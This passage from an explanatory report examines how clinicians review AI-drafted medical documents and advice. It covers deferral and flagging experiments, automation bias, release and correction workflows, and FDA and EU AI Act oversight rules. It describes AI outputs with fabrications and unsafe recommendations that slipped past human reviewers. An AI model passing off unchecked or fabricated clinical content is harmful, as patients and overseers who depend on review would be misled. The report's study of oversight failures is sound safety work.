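| Needed treatment missed (false negative) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing clinicians the wrong scores significantly reduced their accuracy and increased both unnecessary and missed treatments. When the AI deferred and withheld those scores, unnecessary treatment returned to about its level without AI, and the remaining gap in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. But clinicians still missed significantly more treatments than they did without AI, about 11 more for every 100 that patients needed.

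The increase in false negatives is relative to working without AI. Withholding the wrong scores led to about as many missed treatments as showing them, and far fewer unnecessary ones. Withholding was therefore probably the better of the two AI options, although the paper reports significance tests only against the cases without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

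Some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. The scores still on screen may also have made the conditions they referred to come to mind more easily. A doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure might treat the pneumonia without checking for heart failure.

Clinicians can feel reassured when a tool shows no result, because they learn to rely on its negative results. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, a doctor who had heard that the tool's sensitivity was high described "mental reassurance" when it reported a scan as normal. A doctor used to that reassurance might feel it even when the tool has made no assessment.

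Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by 2 points among those who had. Familiarity with these tools may help clinicians interpret a deferral correctly. But the clinicians who had used one were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to formally test the difference between the groups.

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for missed treatments with withheld scores runs from 31% to 53%. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison. A real system would also have no diagnoses to determine what to withhold, so it would have to use a proxy such as low confidence, which would let some confident errors through and hide more correct advice.

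A blank can still be better than an unsupported answer. *EndoExtract* (2026) describes software that extracts data from ultrasound reports. One workshop participant preferred empty fields to unsupported values and saw a blank as an honest signal that evidence was missing. That works when the reader knows what a blank means. If the software drafting the discharge summary silently removed "continue apixaban", the patient's general practitioner might think she no longer needed a blood thinner. The summary should instead say, "Apixaban: stopped on day 3. Restart date not decided."

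### Flags and the reviewer's attention

Software can also leave the draft intact and flag doubtful statements. Bedi and colleagues found that a rule for withholding whole summaries would have rejected 28% to 84% of them to meet its safety target. Flagging individual sentences met the same target by marking 8% to 24% of them.

Flags can direct attention to errors, but they can also draw it away from unflagged text. In the earlier example of 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, reviewers who gave every output the same attention caught 30%, or 15. With flags, suppose they catch 70% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others, because they have come to treat unflagged text as safe. The number they catch then depends on how many errors the flags cover:

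flags cover 30 errors: 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 23

flags cover 10 errors: 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 11

Good flags raise the number of errors caught from 15 without flags to 23, while poor flags lower it to 11. The break-even point is about 17 errors, or a third of the total.

The flags in Bedi and colleagues' study covered far more than a third. An AI model rated five times how well the source supported each summary sentence, and the software flagged sentences whose average rating fell at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers used documents in which a stronger model, GPT-5, had already labelled the errors. They required that

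n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.15

where *n* is the number of documents and *R* is the share containing at least one unflagged fabrication. With 350 documents, this allows at most 51 with an unflagged fabrication. The resulting flags covered 83% to 95% of the fabrications that GPT-5 had labelled, and 88% of those that clinicians identified in a smaller sample.

About one in eight hospital discharge summaries still contained an unflagged fabrication. The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers simulated labelling mistakes that matched the rating model's own, the share rose to 27%. Such mistakes are plausible because both models came from the same family.

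Reviewers may not respond to flags as the example assumes. In one test, three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, completed 75 reviews, about half of them with flags. They edited 51% of the flagged fabrications and 58% of the unflagged ones. If reviewers generally behaved like this, flagging fabrications would make little difference. But three people are too few to settle the question, and one of them rewrote most of the summaries from scratch.

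The software also highlighted source sentences that the summary seemed to have left out. The share of omissions highlighted by either the clinician or the software rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time. This measure counts any omission the software highlights, even if the clinician ignores it. According to an automated check, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without the software's help, so there is no evidence that the highlights got more of the missing information into the final summaries.

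### What a disagreement should lead to

A reviewer can correct an error that a flag reveals, but if the flag reveals a genuine disagreement, somebody has to decide what to do. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues against three general rules for disagreements between a clinician and an AI system: that the clinician should defer to the AI, that the clinician should overrule it, and that another clinician should always give a second opinion.

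Their example is close to the apixaban case. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, while the doctor prefers close monitoring without the drug. If the doctor defers to the AI, the decision may ignore things the AI had no data on, such as the patient's bad experiences with blood thinners. Overruling the AI discards whatever it extracted from the records of similar patients. A second opinion could delay urgent treatment or add a third recommendation.

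Pozzi and colleagues want the doctor to suspend judgement and work out why the two recommendations differ. They may rest on different evidence, give different weight to the same evidence, or reflect different values. Both recommendations in the example are cautious, but one reduces the risk of a clot and the other the risk of bleeding. The doctor might then look for more evidence, repeat a test, adjust the treatment or refer the patient to a specialist.

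In Pozzi and colleagues' example, the doctor could settle on a short course of the blood thinner. This compromise is not necessarily safer, because a patient who doesn't need the drug would still face a higher risk of bleeding. They also reject a standard protocol for all disagreements, which leaves hospitals to decide which disagreements deserve a busy doctor's time.

Their doubts about general rules fit the experimental evidence. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists mostly kept their own answers when they disagreed with the AI. They kept 487 of 569 correct answers (86%) when the AI was wrong, but switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) when they were wrong and the AI was right. By contrast, participants in the heart-sound experiment described earlier gave up many correct answers.

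Agreement between the doctor and the AI can also mislead, because both may be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues discuss this as "false confirmation". After seeing the AI's output, trainee radiologists in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually raising it, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. Some of these changes may have come from reading the image a second time, which the study could not rule out because it had no group that did so without AI.

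In the discharge case, the draft would seem consistent with the cardiologist's note to a doctor who had read only that note. But the draft's instruction came from the outdated admission list, so the match would be no evidence about whether it was safe to restart the drug.

### The approval screen for the discharge case

The software should replace "continue apixaban" with an open question. Beside the approve button, the screen would state that the ward team stopped apixaban on day 3 after a bleed and ask: "When should the patient restart apixaban?" The two notes would appear underneath, with equal prominence and links to the full text:

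| Cardiology, day 5 | Gastroenterology, day 5 |
|---|---|
| Restart at discharge | Wait until day 12 |

The doctor would then have three options:

- Choose a restart date and record the reason. The software puts the date in the summary and the medication list.
- Ask the specialists. The software sends each of them the question and the other's note, and the summary remains a draft until the doctor has an answer.
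- Defer the decision and sign the rest. The summary states that apixaban is on hold, who will decide when to restart it, and by what date.

The software should not preselect an option, because a hurried doctor might accept it without weighing the notes. If the decision is deferred, the patient goes without apixaban until someone makes it. Until day 12 this amounts to following the gastroenterologist's advice, but after that she is unprotected against stroke for longer than either specialist recommended. The summary therefore needs a named person and a date.

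The question should appear beside the approve button rather than behind a link. "Continue apixaban" looks routine, so mostly doctors who already had doubts would open the link.

This argument is based on how reviewers behave, and none of the studies discussed here tested the placement in clinical use. Kazemzadeh and Naderi's untested design would show warnings and evidence in the radiologist's workspace before sign-off. The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' test saw flags during their review, but they worked on benchmark documents, and the researchers did not compare positions on the screen.

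More warnings could also cause fatigue, because clinicians often dismiss alerts that appear too often or seem irrelevant to the patient. To meet Bedi and colleagues' target for omissions in hospital discharge records, the software had to highlight about 236 of the 358 source sentences in an average record. In the test with clinicians, only about 18% of the highlighted sentences were true omissions.

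Fatigue could cancel the benefit of even good flags. In the flagging example, where flags cover 30 of the 50 errors, reviewers catch two of the unflagged ones. To match the 15 errors they would catch under uniform review, they need to find 13 of the 30 flagged errors, or 43%. If fatigue pushes them below that rate, they catch fewer errors than they would under uniform review.

The space beside the approve button should therefore hold very few kinds of warning. A good test is whether signing would settle an open question about the patient's treatment without the doctor realising it. Conflicting instructions would qualify, as would a draft that continues a drug the ward team has stopped. Doubtful wording could be marked in the text, and less important omissions could be listed separately. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes should not appear there, because it would be the same on every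 draft and doctors would learn to ignore the space.

However, keeping warnings rare makes their absence more reassuring, and the results from Jabbour and colleagues suggest that this reassurance can be risky. When there is no warning, the screen could list what the software compared, such as medication orders and specialist notes from this admission, and name any records it could not open.

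## How does a reviewer see what changed and correct it in time?

Suppose the doctor in the fictional discharge case sees the open question about apixaban on day 6 and phones both specialists. They agree that the patient should restart the drug on day 12, five days after she is due to go home. Their decision protects her only if the software releases the corrected summary, discards the old line and updates every other document that repeated it.

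*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a failed correction. A healthy London man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. He had recently been to hospital with tonsillitis. His general practice used an AI tool called Annie to summarise incoming documents, and its summary listed type 2 diabetes, chest pain and probable heart disease, along with medicines and doses. It also placed the hospital in "Health City". According to a National Health Service (NHS) representative, a staff member noticed the mistake and began correcting it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. The false entry apparently led to the screening invitation.

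In a study of detection rates, this reviewer would have counted as a success.

### From draft to release

A release process can prevent this kind of failure if it separates the draft from anything that affects care:

1. The software stores the draft outside the patient's record, where only the reviewer can open it.
2. It keeps every linked action inactive. Messages stay unsent, the pharmacy cannot see the prescription, and no new diagnosis enters the record.
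3. The reviewer edits the draft, rejects it, or escalates it to someone with more knowledge or authority.
4. The reviewer approves one exact version.
5. The software releases that version and no other.

Approval has to apply to an exact version because a draft can change between reading and signing. A colleague may edit it, or the software may regenerate it when a blood result arrives. To detect this, the software can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if even one character changes. It stores the hash at approval, recalculates it before release, and stops the release if the two differ.

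A hash alone would not have helped the man with tonsillitis, because the staff member saved the wrong version and the software filed it. To prevent the error, the software would also have had to withdraw the original as soon as someone started editing it. A hash also doesn't detect changes in the patient's condition. If a patient started bleeding again after the doctor signed, the text would still match but the plan could be wrong, so the software should reopen the draft when a relevant new entry is added to the record.

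HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health data, defines statuses that software can attach to a clinical document. A "preliminary" document may be incomplete or unverified, while a "final" one is complete and has been verified by an appropriate person. HL7 notes that many workflows release only final documents. This is safer for AI drafts, because a "preliminary" label is useless if the receiving software doesn't display it. However, the "final" label shows only that someone verified the document, not how carefully they did so.

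### Google's test of withheld advice

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a release process of this kind in simulated consultations. Google's g-AMIE system interviews a patient by text chat but withholds any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A separate AI component screens each reply and rewrites it if it contains such advice. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads both beside the full transcript, edits them as needed, and either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

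Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had conducted the interview, and another 19 physicians rated the results.

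| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

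The table doesn't show how g-AMIE compares with ordinary care. Physicians normally give advice as they talk to a patient, and none of the human interviewers had training in withholding it. The consultations were text-only and used actors and constructed cases. Google's parent company funded the study.

The reviewing physicians contributed less than the overall quality suggests. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They approved 93.3% of its messages, but the independent raters considered only half of their decisions on g-AMIE's cases appropriate. In another 43.3% of those cases, the raters thought the physician had not edited the message properly.

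Some of this may reflect the ratings rather than the review. g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better than those of the other groups, so edits had more room to make them worse. Reviewers often shortened its long notes by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, which a rater might have counted as a loss. Vedadi and colleagues also report that reviewers consistently corrected fabrications, but they base this on a qualitative reading and give no detection rate. The study is still good evidence that software can hold advice back until a physician decides, but little evidence that the physician's edits then improve it.

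Review took about 40% less physician time than full text consultations in an earlier Google study. But holding advice until a physician reviews it delays care, and the reviewers complained that they had too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. A patient with signs of an emergency needs a direct route to urgent care that doesn't depend on when a physician opens the draft.

Vedadi and colleagues contrast their approach with Mo, a chat service in which a general practitioner must rate every AI reply within 15 minutes. If patients see a reply before the doctor has rated it, they can act on unchecked advice.

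Google's system has since interviewed real patients with urgent concerns at a primary care practice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that the people supervising the interviews in real time never had to stop one for safety reasons. That is an encouraging result for the interviews, but it doesn't show whether a physician would catch a wrong draft afterwards.

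### Effects before approval

Some outputs affect care before a clinician has anything to approve. If software reorders a radiologist's worklist, the radiologist still reads every scan, but some patients wait longer. At ten minutes per scan, moving a patient from third to eighteenth place adds 150 minutes. The final report could be correct and still arrive too late. Clinicians therefore need to approve the ranking rule before the hospital switches it on, and set a maximum wait that the software cannot override.

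Risk scores similarly affect which patients get attention. Nurses who respond to high sepsis scores have less time for patients with low ones, and nobody signs off a score that produced no alert. Before the score is in use, clinicians can check the choice of alert threshold by testing it on the hospital's own past patients. Routine observations for all patients, whatever their score, would give staff a chance to find those the software missed.

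A colleague may also read a draft before the reviewer does. In the discharge case, a ward pharmacist could open the summary on day 6, see "continue apixaban" and pack the tablets for the patient to take home. If only the reviewer can open the draft, the pharmacist has to wait for the approved version or ask the doctor.

Reviewers can also anchor on the AI's first suggestion well before the approval decision. Asking them to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's adds an earlier check, but the experiments described earlier gave little reason to rely on it alone. Evidence from Kenyan clinics supports the same conclusion. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians wrote their notes, requested advice from GPT-4o and could then revise what they had written. Physicians on the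 review panel judged that 115 of the responses contained potentially harmful recommendations. The clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, or 58% in total.

The advice also reduced risks in the clinicians' original notes in 118 visits, and follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad recommendations. Recording a judgement first had one clear benefit, because the saved notes let the panel see what clinicians had changed after reading the advice.

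### Unsafe steps behind a correct diagnosis

An AI system that advises staff throughout a hospital stay can influence care many times before it produces a final output. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correct final diagnosis can hide earlier unsafe advice. They used 96 heart admissions from a Chinese hospital, 96 from a US hospital database and 108 teaching cases. At each stage, an AI system received only the evidence available by then, recommended tests and treatments, and advised whether to discharge the patient. Clinicians rated a sample of 300 complete runs for the harm each recommendation could have caused if staff had followed it.

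In the Chinese admissions, 55.2% of the runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one earlier proposal that could have caused moderate or severe harm (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The share was 76.2% for the US admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese admissions, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe proposal. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

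A moderate risk at each step can affect most admissions. In the Chinese cases, 23% of decisions at admission and 28% of those at intermediate stages were potentially unsafe. If four decisions each carry an independent 25% risk, the chance that at least one is unsafe is:

1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 0.68, or 68%.

The observed share was lower, perhaps because unsafe proposals tended to occur in the same runs.

These figures depend heavily on what clinicians consider harmful. In a pilot, ten raters assessed the same 50 errors and agreed on which were potentially unsafe only slightly more often than expected by chance. The raters in the main study knew each patient's final diagnosis, which can make an earlier omission look more obvious than it was. Chen and colleagues did not rate the treating doctors' decisions in the same way, so the results cannot show whether the AI was less safe than the hospital's staff.

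A hospital can't rely on reviewing the final document alone. Suppose an AI system had advised continuing apixaban on day 3 and the ward team had followed the advice until the patient's bleeding got worse. A summary on day 6 could correctly say "restart on day 12" and contain no sign of the earlier advice. Staff therefore need to approve or reject each recommendation while they can still act on it.

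### Sending a draft back

A reviewer who finds an error can correct the text or ask the AI to try again. Chen and colleagues tested the second option by stopping runs at their first error and giving the AI different kinds of feedback. One kind only rejected what the AI had done and told it to reconsider. Another explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Clinicians rated what happened next for 150 errors.

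| Result | Bare rejection | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved and next decision defensible, with no serious potential harm | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated unsafe proposal within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Corrections that explained the error worked about equally well as a structured form or as ordinary prose. A "reject" button should prompt the reviewer to explain what is wrong, because the AI often repeats the error without that information.

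New problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after an explained correction (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Chen and colleagues suggest that the AI sometimes kept applying a correction after the evidence had changed. For example, an AI told to withhold apixaban because of a bleed might still leave it out after day 12. A correction with an end date, such as "withhold until day 12", would reduce that risk.

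The experiment tested how the AI responded to a correction, not whether a busy doctor would find the error or explain it well. The AI also made its next decision at a later point in the case, whereas a regenerated summary covers the same events again, so the rates could differ for summaries. The results are still a good reason to check a new draft for errors other than the one that prompted it.

### Three comparisons

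Comparing the draft with the previous record shows the reviewer what approval would change. For the man with tonsillitis, it would have shown two serious diagnoses and several medicines being added. But the result depends on which part of the record the software uses. In the discharge case, a comparison with the admission medication list would show no change to apixaban, while one with the current orders would show that the draft restarts a stopped drug. Neither comparison can reveal an error that the draft copied from the record it is compared with.

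If the AI has regenerated a draft, the reviewer needs to compare the new draft with the earlier one. The second version might correct the apixaban line but drop a follow-up blood test, and a doctor who checked only apixaban would miss this. The comparison won't show errors that both drafts share, such as failing to mention the bleed. Language models also tend to reword whole paragraphs, so a word-by-word comparison could highlight most of the page. A list of changes in drugs, doses, diagnoses and follow-up tasks would be easier to read, but could miss a change from "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia".

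Comparing the text awaiting signature with the AI's original shows what the clinician has changed. Clinicians can use this comparison just before approval to confirm that the software has kept their corrections. The staff member who corrected the tonsillitis summary would have seen "no changes" and known that something was wrong. After release, the same comparison helps a hospital determine whether an error came from the AI or from an edit. It cannot show whether the clinician read the unchanged text, which is one reason edit rates are a poor measure of review. It also does not identify AI advice that clinicians put into their own words, as some did in Kenya.

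The hospital can make this last comparison only if it keeps the AI's original draft. Kazemzadeh and Naderi's radiology design would log users' edits and the model and template versions. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide for systems that use HL7's data-exchange standard, adds a tag for data that AI has influenced and describes a record of the model, its input and its output. The guide is still in trial use. The patient's general practitioner could learn from a tag on a whole document that AI was involved, but not which sentences it wrote.

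### Carrying the correction through

Correcting the apixaban line in the summary leaves the patient at risk if other documents still contain the old instruction.

| Document | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | Continue apixaban | Stopped on day 3 after a bleed; restart on day 12 |
| Prescription | Apixaban from discharge | Apixaban from day 12 |
| Medication list | Apixaban: current | Apixaban: on hold until day 12 |
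| Patient leaflet | Keep taking your blood thinner | Do not take apixaban, your blood thinner, until day 12, even if you have tablets at home |
| General practitioner's letter | No change to regular medicines | Apixaban on hold after a bleed; restart on day 12 |

The doctor corrects the prescription first because the pharmacy may act on it within minutes. If the pharmacist has already packed the tablets, someone must ask for the bag back or relabel it, as well as change the order on the screen. The doctor must also correct the medication list, or the next AI draft could copy "continue apixaban" from it again.

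The leaflet and the letter are easy to miss because the original versions don't name the drug. A search for "apixaban" would not find "keep taking your blood thinner" or "no change to regular medicines". The patient took apixaban before her admission, so she may well have a box at home. Her general practitioner may have a repeat prescription running, which would continue unless the letter includes an instruction to pause it. In both documents, the software should replace "day 12" with a calendar date, since neither reader is likely to know which day the hospital counted as day 1.

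A more reliable approach is to record the decision once, with the drug, its status, the restart date and the reason, and produce all five documents from that entry. When the doctor changes the entry, the software marks the documents as outdated and prepares new versions. The doctor still has to check each document's wording, because an AI could turn a correct entry into a misleading sentence.

Preston and colleagues argue that organisations need to decide in advance how staff will resolve discrepancies between notes, orders and other parts of the record. Warning clinicians about an error may not be enough to get it corrected. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in which an AI system raised a red alert when it classified a clinician's entry as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly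 or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified.

Those alerts concerned clinical judgement, which leaves more room for disagreement than two conflicting dates. But they suggest a hospital shouldn't expect a warning to get every document corrected. For a high-risk drug such as apixaban, the software could block the release of all five documents until their instructions match, with an emergency override that requires a reason.

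### When the error is found after release

Suppose instead that the doctor misses the error, the patient goes home on day 7 and a pharmacist notices the error on day 9. Apixaban is usually taken twice a day, so the patient could already have taken four doses. Before anyone edits the record, someone should phone her, tell her to stop taking it, ask about bleeding and arrange a clinical assessment if she needs one.

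The hospital then issues a new version of the summary. HL7's status for this is "amended", which means that someone changed the document after it was released as final and an authorised person verified the result. The original should remain available, clearly marked as replaced, because staff may need to know what a colleague relied on when they acted. HL7 has a separate status, "entered in error", for documents that nobody should treat as valid, such as one written about the wrong patient. That status would suit the tonsillitis summary, which described illnesses the man didn't have. The discharge summary needs only an amendment, because most of it is still correct.

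Recall means removing the old version wherever the hospital still controls it, such as in the patient portal and the shared record. The hospital can't recall a printed leaflet or a letter that another organisation has already filed, so it has to notify whoever received them. A corrected summary sent without explanation can look like a duplicate, so the notice should open with the change and the action required: "Correction: the patient should not take apixaban until day 12. Please pause any repeat prescription." The hospital should ask the general practitioner to confirm that they have done this, and phone if no reply arrives that day.

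To find everyone who should get the notice, the hospital needs a record of who received or opened each version, and when. It also needs to trace how other people and systems used the old version. Correcting the false diabetes diagnosis in the man's record would not by itself have cancelled his screening appointment, because the invitation had already gone out. In the discharge case, a community pharmacy might have added apixaban to its own list, or another clinic's AI might have included it in a new summary. An access log doesn't record who read a printed copy or retyped the instruction elsewhere, so the hospital should also use the notice to ask recipients to check their own records and pass the correction on to anyone they sent the summary to.

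## What do laws and professional rules require of the reviewer?

Most rules on AI in clinical care require a qualified person to take part in a decision. Fewer require that person to be able to find an error, and none of the rules below sets a required detection rate or a minimum review time. Some rules apply to the software's maker, and others to the hospital, the clinician or the insurer.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Meaningful review or only involvement? |
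|---|---|---|---|
| US device exclusion | Software maker that wants to avoid device regulation | Software intended to let a professional review the basis for its advice | Meaningful review, but only as a design aim |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Maker of a high-risk system | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Meaningful review, as a matter of design |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital using a high-risk system | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | Most of the conditions for meaningful review |
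| Texas SB 1188 | Clinician using AI for diagnosis | Review of every record created with AI | Review, with no test of whether it works |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurer | A licensed professional decides medical necessity after considering the patient's history | Review of specific evidence |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurer | A medical director reviews each denial and uses independent judgement | Individual review, with no minimum effort |

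### The US test for decision-support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and the maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
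2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Under the fourth criterion, the law relies on the doctor's judgement instead of FDA's only if the doctor can check the reasoning behind the software's recommendations. Otherwise, the software remains a device, and FDA can demand evidence that it works.

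FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the test. This guidance, issued on 29 January, replaced a version from 6 January. It recommends that makers describe in plain language who should use the software, for which patients, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. The most important information should come first, so that the reader isn't overloaded. Source links could partly meet this guidance by showing which entry in the patient's record a recommendation came from.

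One of the guidance's examples is software that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It names the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and flags any expected data missing from the record. A doctor could use this information to find a wrong recommendation. But the guidance is not binding, and a maker can choose another approach that satisfies the statute.

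FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review advice meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision, reasoning that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from ordinary clinical data can therefore avoid device requirements, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. An article in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings.

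This limit concerns the urgency of the decision, not the doctor's workload. In the guidance's examples, the professional is simply "expected to have sufficient time and training". A discharge summary is rarely urgent, but a doctor with a dozen to sign before lunch may have only a few minutes for each.

#### One recommendation or several

FDA interprets the third criterion to mean that software should offer options rather than instructions. A prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation meets the criterion, but a specific directive does not. Under an exception added in 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

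The agency did not ask for public comment on these changes. Gonzalez and Newberger consider this unusual for revisions of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The preference for lists assumes that a doctor who sees several options will compare them. Doctors may not do this, because the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment usually followed a ranked list even when its top diagnosis was wrong.

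In the fictional discharge case, the draft's instruction would be hard to fit within the exclusion. FDA includes discharge papers among the summaries that can qualify, but "continue apixaban" reads as a directive, and the specialists had proposed two different restart dates. FDA also expects recommendations to be based on inputs that include all material information, and the admission medication list omits the bleed. The software's maker could reply that the line only repeats the record and recommends nothing. The software's status would then depend on whether FDA agreed.

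#### What the test leaves out

The statutory test depends on what the maker intends the software to enable. The FDA notes that some makers may need to run usability tests, but a maker doesn't have to show that doctors catch wrong recommendations. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study showed that access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that doctors will catch them.

The exclusion also imposes no duty on the doctor or the hospital. A hospital would not breach this part of the law if it bought qualifying software and gave its doctors no time to open the supporting information. FDA doesn't assess such software before sale, so patients would then have neither the regulator's check nor the doctor's.

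Image-reading software can't use the exclusion, however well it displays its evidence. FDA may choose not to regulate software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings, but software that analyses the scan itself is a device. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that in 2026 FDA gave its Breakthrough Device designation to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, and doesn't mean FDA has cleared either tool for sale.

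FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI devices more broadly. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to grade risk by how far the software acts on its own and how badly a wrong output could harm the patient. FDA would treat software that works under continuous clinician supervision differently from fully autonomous software. This distinction makes sense only if supervisors catch a reasonable share of errors, and earlier experiments suggest FDA shouldn't assume they do. The discussion paper is not guidance and doesn't commit the agency to this approach.

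### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to describing meaningful review. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

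Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to organisations, such as hospitals, that use high-risk AI systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that a hospital must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The fine for breaching obligations on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

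The two articles cover much of what a reviewer needs, including the authority to reject an output. Article 26 doesn't mention time, although a regulator could reasonably treat time as part of "necessary support". A hospital that trained its doctors well but gave them only thirty seconds to review each draft would then breach Article 26. Neither article requires the hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers find, so the hospital might not notice that its oversight had failed.

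Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, doubt that formal oversight produces independent judgement. They propose replacing "human in the loop" with a "human-in-reasoning" standard, which would require the clinician to understand what an output is for, test it against the patient's circumstances, and record reasons for following or rejecting it in high-stakes decisions. This standard is not current law. Recorded reasons would be better evidence of a doctor's thinking than a signature, although a hurried doctor could still write a standard reason without checking anything.

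#### Which medical AI, and from when

Clinical software can become high-risk by two routes, which have different dates. The first covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that an independent "notified body" must assess before sale. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emergency patient triage and the pricing of health insurance.

The EU postponed both dates in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. For medical devices that need a notified body, Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) gives 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The August 2028 date would apply to most AI for diagnosis or treatment advice, because it would reach the high-risk category through the device route. Guides written before the amendment, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues,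 give August 2026.

Some clinical AI falls outside both routes. Whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to be used for. A tool that advises a doctor when to restart apixaban would probably be a device, while one that only transcribes a consultation might not be. Articles 14 and 26 wouldn't apply to the transcription tool unless it was high-risk for another reason, even though one of its errors could end up in a treatment plan.

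Older systems may also be exempt. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. This is assessed by type and model. A hospital might therefore use an unchanged product well after August 2028 with no duty under Article 26 to provide trained overseers. Separate provisions cover systems intended for public authorities, so public hospitals would need to check whether those apply to them.

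The requirements for devices could still change before they apply. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit parts of the AI Act where device law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must set out the details by August 2027. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. According to Mondaq, this proposal would put some software in a lower risk class. If that software no longer needed a notified body, it would stop being high-risk through the device route.

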